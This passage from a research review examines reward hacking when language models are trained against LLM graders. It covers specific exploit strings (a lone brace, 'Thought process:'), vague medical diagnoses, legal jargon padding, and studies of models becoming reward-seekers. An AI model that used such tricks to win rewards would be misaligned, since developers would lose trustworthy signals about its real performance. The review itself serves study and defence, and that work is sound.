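The chest pain question is suitable for this kind of training if it includes the heart tracing and the troponin result, asks for the single most likely diagnosis and says how specific the answer should be. "How would you treat this patient over the next month?" is unsuitable because the plan depends on his other illnesses, his risk of bleeding, what the hospital can offer and what he wants, and the reference would record only one doctor's choice. Legal arguments, recommendations on interest rates and interpretations of historical events have the same problem. Questions about current law or medical guidelines can work, but only if they specify a date and a jurisdiction.

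A practical test for ambiguity is to have two experts answer a question without seeing the reference answer. If their answers differ because one of them made a mistake, they can correct the mistake and keep the question. If each accepts the other's answer as equally good, a grader with a single reference would reward one expert and penalise the other.

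## How trained models exploit graders that hold the reference

A grader can give false rewards even when the question is clear and the reference is correct. The grader is a language model, and the policy writes part of the text it reads. Having the reference doesn't force the grader to compare the answer with it. A rule-based checker will always reject an empty answer when the reference is 14. A language model predicts a verdict from the text it is given, and strange text can make "correct" the likely continuation.

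Huang and colleagues tried 13 types of non-answer on various graders that had the reference. These included lone punctuation marks, random characters, confident claims to have solved the problem, ready-made verdicts and instructions to the grader. Ma and colleagues' grader accepted 28.5% of the answers that claimed to be correct but showed no working. Qwen2.5-72B, the large grader in Su and colleagues' experiments, accepted 1.2% of the non-answers on average, but a mathematical version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

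Telling the grader to reject nonsense does not always solve the problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave that instruction to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and it still accepted a single opening brace as the answer to 84.7% of 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prompt, never accepted the brace.

### A better grader that failed in training

Huang and colleagues began with a 1.5B DeepSeek model that reasons before it gives a verdict. They collected a larger model's answers to 1,000 maths problems and had GPT-4o label the answers. The small model then judged the same answers, and they trained it on about 20,000 of its judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's.

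The training improved the grader's results on ordinary tests. Among answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the grader recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

They then used the grader to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. As an independent check, they had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). The reward and GPT-4o's scores agreed for about 450 steps. Then the reward jumped, GPT-4o's scores fell steeply and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The policy had started to answer with single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. With the untuned version of the grader, the reward and GPT-4o's scores kept agreeing.

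The reward and GPT-4o's verdicts diverged after 400 steps on a second maths dataset and after about 200 steps in a third experiment, on WebInstruct-verified. In the third experiment, the average reward ended up about 0.2 higher than it would have been under GPT-4o's verdicts. The table shows the policies' scores. The maths columns are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column is GPQA-Diamond.

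| Source of the reward | First maths dataset | Second maths dataset | WebInstruct-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the untuned grader | 57.3 | | |
| Rules, then Ma and colleagues' grader | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned grader | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The maths scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show the collapse. Even so, the fine-tuned grader did worse than rules alone on the second dataset. On GPQA-Diamond, the policy trained with it finished one question below its starting score, while the other rewards clearly improved the policy. The grader had learned only from maths answers, which may have made it less reliable on other subjects.

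The ordinary tests missed the weakness because they contained real attempts at the problems, as the 20,000 training examples very probably did too. A grader can get better at telling good attempts from bad ones while getting worse at detecting that there is no attempt. When the answer is empty, the grader has only the reference to evaluate, and may confirm that the reference is correct.

### Graders that give a direct verdict

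Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify, a grader that gives its verdict without reasoning first. In the probes, its two versions accepted at most 1.1% of the non-answers of each main type. When they trained a policy with the 3B version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's check. The policy scored 21.7% on the AIME 2024 competition in the final steps, slightly above the best result with any other grader on that dataset (20.4%).

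A grader that gives its verdict directly may be harder to exploit than one that writes out its reasoning first, for two reasons. The policy's text can mislead a reasoning grader before it reaches a verdict, while a direct grader has no intermediate text to influence. The direct grader's training also concentrated on separating right answers from wrong ones, which may have taught it to ignore irrelevant wording.

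Neither explanation is proven, because xVerify also differs from the other graders in size and training data. Lyu and colleagues had switched off Qwen3.6's reasoning mode when it accepted the braces, so skipping the reasoning is probably not enough by itself to protect a grader. Direct graders also have a drawback, since the graders that led to the best policies in the earlier experiments with matrices and other complex answers reasoned first.

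### Which flaw a policy finds first

Ma and colleagues' grader and the untuned DeepSeek model both failed many probes, yet neither caused a collapse in Huang and colleagues' runs. A flaw affects training only if the policy sometimes writes the text that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the grader accepts it

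The expected number of rewarded exploits per training step is the number of responses times the fraction that contain the exploit times the rate at which the grader accepts it. Suppose the policy writes a lone symbol in 4% of its responses and the grader accepts it 63% of the time. With 256 responses per step, that gives about 6.5 rewarded exploits. If the policy writes the symbol in only 0.3% of its responses, the number falls to about 0.5.

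Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such text unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns in the study. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns:

1. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers and replaced some of these with the patterns. Each pattern took up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.
2. They made three starting policies and rotated the amounts, so that each pattern was rare in one policy and common in another. The graders' acceptance rates did not change.
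3. They measured how often each policy produced each pattern, multiplied by the acceptance rates and recorded the results before training.
4. They trained with GRPO for 300 steps. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers of that type, accepted by the grader, had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

The 36 main runs used seven graders. In 24 of them, four graders supplied rewards for all three policies, with separate runs for hard and easy questions. Nine more runs tested the other three graders on hard questions, and the remaining three were controls with no planted patterns.

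Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure, which is the grader's acceptance rate multiplied by the policy's production rate. Ranking patterns by acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in six runs, and ranking them by production rate alone would have identified it in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither rate.

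Exposure's advantage over the acceptance rate is smaller when predicting only whether a pattern will take off at some point. In the runs with the first four graders, exposure had an AUC of 0.974 and the acceptance rate had 0.937. The grader's ordinary accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, worse than guessing. A more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned DeepSeek grader was more accurate than the untuned one on the policy's own answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the untuned one. On hard questions, all three starting policies exploited the fine-tuned grader, and only one exploited the untuned grader.

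Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the time until it counted as exploited. Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by that point. No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step was exploited within the 300 steps.

Two other projects found similar dynamics. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small models on puzzles in which the right action was rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The chance of learning it depended on the expected number of groups in which it won, and reached 50% at about 35 groups. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics. It predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink by combining how common the behaviour was before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward.

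The main weakness of Lyu and colleagues' study is that they planted the patterns, which replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any developer would include by accident. In six further runs they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again determined which pattern won every time. But all the questions were mathematical with whole-number answers, and the policy was small. A larger policy might find tricks that none of the 14 patterns covers.

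Huang and colleagues did not need to plant an exploit in their policy. Their runs used 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues' runs, so even a very rare pattern had many chances to appear and earn a reward.

### Why hard questions are riskier

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard questions, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Among runs with planted patterns, it occurred in 12 of 21 on hard questions and none of 12 on easy ones, even though some patterns in the easy runs had high exposure.

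GRPO explains much of the difference because it rewards an answer for scoring higher than the rest of its group. At the start of training, the exploitable graders accepted about a fifth of responses to hard questions and almost two-thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard question as on an easy one. On easy questions, a pattern that the grader accepts half the time earns less than a typical honest attempt, so training discourages it. In one run on hard questions, exposure pointed to the wrong pattern because the grader accepted that pattern 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of all the policy's responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

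The hard and easy questions came partly from different sources, which could also have affected the results. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found the same tendency with a different kind of checker. Models had to find a rule that explains why some trains travel east and others west, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A program accepted any rule that sorted the given trains correctly, and some models just listed the eastbound trains by name. Together, the models produced 40 such shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones.

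Dropping questions that a policy always solves, or moving to harder ones as it improves, makes rewards for correct answers scarcer and each exploit the grader accepts more valuable to the policy.

### Defences and what they achieve

**Rules before the grader.** Huang and colleagues ran a rule-based checker first and passed only the answers it rejected to each of their graders. This can't stop an exploit, because an answer that is only a brace, once rejected by the rules, goes to the grader, which may accept it.

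A rule that rejects known exploits outright stops them, but the policy may find another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that had originally become dominant, and a different one began to spread rapidly 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure correctly identified the new dominant pattern in three of the four runs.

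GRPO's KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from an earlier copy of itself. Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both left it out, as many developers now do because it slows learning. The two groups' runs therefore show what happens without that protection.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared it with an alternative. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy makes the reward drop. Honest solutions should be less fragile. Gradient regularisation therefore penalises steepness:

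objective = average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

The gradient measures how quickly the reward changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. In one setup, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

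Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The grader, another small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the true answer and the policy's reasoning and returned a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, by policy size.

| Penalty | 0.5B, rules | 0.5B, grader | 1.5B, rules | 1.5B, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
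| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 20.7 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 41.0 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the 1.5B policy learned to fool the grader and lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The grader had the correct number, so the answers can't have been hard to judge. In the 0.5B experiment, the policy produced excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the 1.5B policy's collapse, and gradient regularisation worked even better. But at both sizes, rule-based rewards without any penalty beat the grader with the best penalty, so rules are the simplest defence when they can check the answers.

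Gradient regularisation could also fail in theory. If a grader accepts a range of similar wrong answers, the exploit sits on a plateau in the reward rather than a peak, and the penalty could even favour it. Ackermann and colleagues mention this possibility but saw no case of it. A medical grader that accepts any vague but plausible diagnosis might be an example.

Lyu and colleagues' method can be used to audit a grader before training. They sampled 4,000 responses from the starting policy for each set of questions, about 5% of the number in one run, and tried each pattern on 471 problems. They tested the threshold of 1.92 expected rewards per step on nine runs with graders they had not used to set it, and it correctly predicted in eight of them whether exploitation would occur. An audit can only cover patterns that someone has thought of, and it predicts only the first exploit. In three of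 the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern, which the grader accepted more often, later replaced the first.

Audits work best alongside an independent check during training, such as Huang and colleagues' use of GPT-4o. The check doesn't prevent exploitation, but developers can use it to tell when to stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint.

Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested each proposed rule again. A rule such as "Eastbound trains carry a red car" still works, while a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. The gap between the rewards and the results of the stricter test kept growing with the original checker but stayed near zero with the stricter one. This is a strong result, but few questions in law or medicine can be changed so simply in a way that keeps a good answer right and makes a shortcut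 fail.

### When a model learns about graders in general

A policy can learn to write an opening brace without knowing that a grader exists. More generally, a model may become reward-seeking: it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them, even against the wishes of its users or developers. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honest work.

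Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated what the grader rewards from what the developer wants by changing a model's beliefs about both. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

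They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At a late checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the influence of beliefs about the grader grew during reinforcement learning. The average influence across 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences about programming style, also tended to grow.

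Learning to exploit a reward may strengthen this tendency. When Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in versions trained to cheat on software tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment at Anthropic, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks. The model cheated on graded tasks. It still refused harmful requests elsewhere, unless the prompt said its response would be graded.

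Not every training run produces reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Training on many subjects could make general strategies of this kind more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough.

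Suppose a training run has 10,000 chances to reinforce a trick, spread evenly over ten subjects. A trick that works only in chemistry, such as repeatedly adding a particular group of atoms, has 1,000 of those chances, while a trick that works in every subject has all 10,000. Answering with an opening brace works in every subject if the same grader marks them all, because the trick doesn't depend on the subject. With the total fixed, adding subjects therefore gives each subject-specific trick fewer chances to be reinforced, but not the tricks that exploit flaws in the shared grader.

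Using a different checker for each subject would keep the subjects from sharing those flaws, but a policy that detects which kind of checker it faces and adapts to it would still have an advantage. Training on varied subjects also favors useful general habits, such as reading the question carefully, so the prediction is not an argument for training on one subject at a time. The prediction is also untested for this method, since none of these studies varied the number of subjects in training with reference answers.

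Training on more subjects also can't remove reward-seeking once it has appeared. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a policy that correctly anticipates the grader gets the same reward as an honest one, so training has nothing to penalise. If the grader's verdicts are right, an independent check of correctness would also miss the reward-seeking, because the answers would be correct. Detecting it takes a test like theirs, in which the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

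## Which domains show the most reward hacking

No published study appears to meet all the conditions needed to show which subjects are easiest to exploit. Such a study would train the same policy against the same grader for the same number of steps, changing only the subject, say from algebra to pharmacology to contract law. The questions would have to be equally hard for the policy, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard ones, and each subject would need an independent check.

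The closest evidence is a comparison of medicine and instruction following by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in both fields and tested four known flaws in the grader. Each flaw added a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a certain layout, a blessing or praise for the response itself. The policy exploited three of the four flaws in each field. It learned to use the favoured words and praise its own responses in both, but exploited the layout only in instruction following and the blessings only in medicine.

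The policy began exploiting flaws in the grader at steps 68, 91 and 460 in medicine and at steps 116, 301 and 478 in instruction following. It was quicker to exploit features that already tended to appear in good answers, so the timing depended on how well each flaw fitted the field. Self-praise did the most damage, cutting the policy's HealthBench score to 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a flaw. However, the graders used rubrics rather than reference answers, and the independent check used the same model as the grader, without the bonus.

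*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also used the same graders in medicine and science, but it measured how useful they were for training, not how policies exploited them. The closest comparison between fields that used reference answers comes from Huang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned grader failed sooner on general science questions than on maths, possibly because it was trained only on maths answers.

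### Near-empty answers in five sets of questions

The widest comparison between subjects, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested graders without training a policy. It followed a training run, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader, in which the policy's responses unexpectedly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only the opening of an answer, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader accepted it even though it had the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs had become "Thought Process:".

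Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty answers on a range of graders:

- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
- "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."
- the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

The questions came from ExamQA, NaturalReasoning and three maths sets: GSM8K, MATH and past papers from the AIME competition. Each grader saw the question and the reference answer. The table shows how often each grader accepted the ten near-empty answers, as an average percentage. A perfect grader would score 0.

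| Grader | ExamQA | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Ma and colleagues' 1.5B grader | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
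| Su and colleagues' 7B grader | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues' 7B grader | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All six general-purpose models in the table accepted more near-empty answers on MATH than on ExamQA, where most questions are about other subjects. This is surprising because numbers are easier to compare than phrases. There were exceptions to the pattern, as GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-7B had their best results on AIME, another mathematics benchmark, and Su and colleagues' grader had trouble only with NaturalReasoning.

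Another experiment suggests why. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. This fits the idea that a grader given an empty answer instead confirms that the reference is correct, which it can do only if the prompt includes the question. This mistake may be more likely in mathematics, where a capable model can often verify the reference.

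Removing the question does not work well in every domain. On NaturalReasoning, it lowered the rate only from 62% to 50%, and Zhao and colleagues caution that graders often need the question outside mathematics. They also asked graders to reason first and took a majority vote of five verdicts, which can help a grader in one subject and make it worse in another. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the rate on ExamQA from 51% to 5% but raised it on GSM8K from 88% to 96%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the rate on all five sets.

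Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues started from Su and colleagues' 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 answers labelled wrong. To make these, they had GPT-4o-mini solve problems step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical example reads "we need to find the mode, median, and average" and stops there. None of the new examples contained any of the ten test strings, but the 7B grader trained on the combined data accepted only 0.1% of the near-empty answers. Its agreement with humans on ordinary answers stayed high, with a κ of 0.90 compared with 0.91 for Su and colleagues' grader.

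These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of the near-empty answers across all five sets, but only 1.2% of the non-answers in Huang and colleagues' maths tests, which used different strings and instructions. This gap is larger than any difference between subjects in the table.

The graders are also old, from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 strings on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and it accepted essentially one, the opening brace. That test covered only mathematics, so it can't show whether newer graders still do worse in mathematics than in other subjects.

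### Vague diagnoses and missing reasoning in medicine

Some exploits depend on the subject. Hua and colleagues trained a policy to list possible diagnoses for pathology cases, with a grader checking the list for the true one. The policy learned to give broad diagnoses that match many diseases. For example, if the grader accepts "B-cell lymphoma" when the true diagnosis is follicular lymphoma, the policy can earn rewards on many other cases with the same answer.

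The policy also added rare diseases to every list, because a few training cases had such a disease as the answer. Some of its diagnoses were impossible for a patient of that sex. The reward formula only lightly penalizes padding. At the first stage, adding a third diagnosis to a list that starts with the right one lowers the reward from 0.78 to 0.73. A response with the correct diagnosis in third place earns 0.06, but if every other response in the group earns nothing, GRPO gives that response as large an advantage as it would for a full reward.

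Hua and colleagues added two checks to the grader's instructions. The first is for contradictions with the case or with basic medical knowledge. The second is for vagueness, and compares the policy's answer with the diagnoses that the original doctors considered and rejected. If the doctors had ruled out mantle cell lymphoma and marginal zone lymphoma, the grader would treat "B-cell lymphoma" as too vague because it also covers those two. A response that fails either check loses 0.3 as well as the credit for its diagnosis. But only 384 of the 959 training cases listed alternative diagnoses, so in the other 60% the grader had no rejected diagnoses to compare the answer with.

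Policies trained on multiple-choice questions have dropped their reasoning instead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, trained a 3B model on 10,178 questions from the American medical licensing exam. A rule gave 1 for the correct letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 if the response did not have a reasoning section followed by an answer section. They describe six stages:

1. The policy ignored the required layout.
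2. It followed the layout but wrote too much.
3. Its reasoning became concise.
4. It named the answer at the start of the reasoning section and wrote little else.
5. It reasoned before the reasoning section began and put only the answer inside.
6. It moved the reasoning back to its proper place, but still took shortcuts on some questions.

When Zhang and colleagues penalised early answers, the policy found other ways to phrase them. Penalising wrong answers made this shortcut more common. At every stage, the rule rewarded only a correct letter in the right layout, and the policy supplied one without the reasoning a doctor would need to check the answer.

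Bin Tarek and Beheshti designed a composite reward against both shortcuts:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × layout penalty

Software calculates the early-answer penalty by measuring how closely the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, the software subtracts half of it from the reward. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.8 therefore earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is less than a correct answer with proper reasoning earns but more than a wrong answer with proper reasoning earns.

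One study trained two 3B models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 other questions from the same source and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The table compares the models trained with and without the penalties.

| Model and test | Shortcuts without penalties | Shortcuts with penalties | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, licensing exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
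| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Pro health | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2, licensing exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2, MMLU-Pro health | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen but not Llama, which took more shortcuts on the unfamiliar questions and got fewer of them right. The measure of shortcuts also used the same kind of phrase matching and word count as the penalties, so a policy that had learned to avoid the listed phrases would score better even if it still skipped the reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues' policy did.

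### Legal style without a legal answer

The most dramatic result in law comes from a reward that ignored correctness. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The reward was a weighted sum of three features, each measured relative to the untrained model:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

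On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.50, the level expected from random guessing, to 0.07, mostly because the policy stopped answering. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% before training to 11% afterwards. The reward rose with length up to about 300 words, more than would fit within the 256-token limit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, and often ended before the answer, which had to come last. When the policy did answer, in roughly 35 cases, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, so it had probably not become worse at law.

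A reference-guided reward would have prevented this collapse, because a response without an answer can't match "yes" or "no". The experiment is more useful as a warning about format checks on legal writing. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained policy's responses passed their test for a plausible format, but only a search of a case database could show whether the cases exist.

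Plausible legal writing can also mislead models that score responses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of good and subtly flawed responses. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the good responses. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each while keeping the length and structure, and law students reviewed the results.

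Eight reward models that score each response without a reference preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of test pairs. They often failed when the flaw was a missing caveat, as when "you may have a claim if you gave notice in time" becomes "you have a claim". One model preferred the good version in only 21% of these pairs. Liu and colleagues also edited the models' final scoring step to make it less sensitive to such flaws, which raised the rate of preferring the good response by 21 points in the targeted categories.

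Five of the eight models did better on the legal and policy pairs than on the general ones, so the legal and policy pairs weren't consistently harder. But the two groups had different authors and different kinds of flaw, so this isn't a fair comparison of subjects either.

### Right answers by the wrong method in science

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models guess, search or rely on a remembered formula when a question calls for a derivation. They had a panel of three leading models check solutions in all three subjects for these shortcuts. The table shows the percentage of solutions the panel flagged.

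| Source of the questions | Mathematics | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Competitions | 38.3 | 32.5 | 15.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.3 | 39.4 | 26.9 |

Difficulty mattered more than subject, though mathematics had the highest rate on the harder questions. Experts who labelled 300 solutions without seeing the panel's verdicts found the same order, flagging 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. The researchers chose the sample to include plenty of suspicious solutions, so these percentages don't estimate how common shortcuts are.

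The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas. If so, selecting training questions with short, checkable answers also favors questions whose answers are easier to guess.

Some flagged solutions are valid. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It found them by taking the sixth root and testing nearby numbers. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the model's final multiplication proves the answer. In a chemistry question, guessing a compound that fits some of the data does not prove that the answer is correct.

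The study evaluated existing models, so it shows shortcuts that a reward for final answers could reinforce, but not that reinforcement learning caused them. Among answers marked correct, the flagged share ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, the overall flagged rate fell from 22% to 7%, and accuracy fell from 42% to 33%.

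### Crude exploits and plausible ones

Developers can spot a crude exploit without knowing the subject, because responses shrink to a few words or the reward jumps within a few steps. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses.

Reward hacking is harder to spot when the wrong answers look plausible. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on GSM8K with graders that had no reference answer. With a 3B grader, the share of a 0.5B policy's test answers that the grader accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted errors were fluent solutions rather than stray symbols. For example, a 7B grader accepted a solution that gave the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41.

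A grader with the reference would probably have caught that mistake. But a reference lets the grader check only the parts of the answer it covers. If a legal reference gives only the conclusion, it won't reveal a missing caveat in the advice. A vague diagnosis can also technically agree with the reference.

The table lists the main exploits by field and how strong the evidence is.

| Domain | Exploit | Type of reward | Evidence | Strength |
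|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Symbols and empty openings | Grader with a reference | Collapsed runs by Huang and colleagues; runs with planted patterns by Lyu and colleagues | Strong |
| Mathematics | Fluent wrong solutions | Grader without a reference | Training runs by Wang, checked against an answer key | Strong, but only for small policies |
| Mixed exam subjects | Near-empty answers | Grader with a reference | Tests of fixed strings by Zhao and colleagues | Good for graders from 2024 and 2025 |
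| General science | Symbols and meaningless text | Grader with a reference | One training run by Huang and colleagues | Moderate |
| Medicine | Vague diagnoses and added rare diseases | Grader with a reference | Description by Hua and colleagues of their own training | Shows that it happens, not how often |
| Medicine | Answers without reasoning | Correct option and layout | Small models trained by Zhang and colleagues and by Bin Tarek and Beheshti | Good for the exploit, weak for the penalties |
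| Law | Citations, jargon and length | Surface features only | One training run by Sahoo and Shenk | Clear, but not about references |
| Law and policy | Missing caveats | Score without a reference | Pairs of responses from Liu and colleagues | Moderate, with no training run |
| Mathematics, physics and chemistry | Correct answers by shortcuts | None, since the models were only evaluated | Panel verdicts and expert labels from Ren and colleagues | Good for frequency, none for training |

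### Low rates or weak checks

Mathematics has the most recorded reward hacking, but it is also where researchers run most of their experiments and can most easily check the results. Whether other fields are safer depends on the type of exploit.

The lower rates on ExamQA for near-empty answers are probably real. A lone colon is a wrong answer in any subject, so it takes no expertise to count how often graders accept one. The result applies to particular graders and prompts, but poor checking can't explain it.

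When answers are plausible, a low measured rate of reward hacking could easily result from a weak check. Ren and colleagues' panel found 76% of the shortcuts that experts had identified in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Shortcuts in law and medicine may be even harder to detect, because a reviewer may need to know whether a precedent still applies or whether a diagnosis is specific enough to guide treatment. Su and colleagues' grader agreed poorly with humans in medicine and other applied sciences, but this was measured on ordinary attempts, not on answers from a policy that had learned the grader's weaknesses.

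Experts could test for this by reviewing answers that the grader had accepted, some from early in training and some from late, without knowing which were which. If they rejected a larger share of the late answers even though the reward had risen, the policy would be learning to satisfy the grader rather than to answer well. About 140 answers from each stage would usually be enough to detect an increase in wrongly accepted answers from 5% to 15%. Detecting a smaller increase would take many more answers, and a doctor or lawyer would have to review each one.

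## Whether the gains carry beyond the benchmarks

A policy can learn something narrow even if it never exploits its grader. A policy trained on short pharmacology questions may improve only on new pharmacology questions, or it may also improve on other medical exams, or even on law questions and logic puzzles. It may also write better treatment plans, and doctors who use it may make fewer mistakes. Improvement on material unlike the training questions is called transfer, and most of the evidence about it comes from exam questions.

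### New questions in the same subject

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured what a policy learns from its grader that carries over to unseen questions. They did 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each run trained the policy on 750 short factual questions and tested it on about 750 others from the same source.

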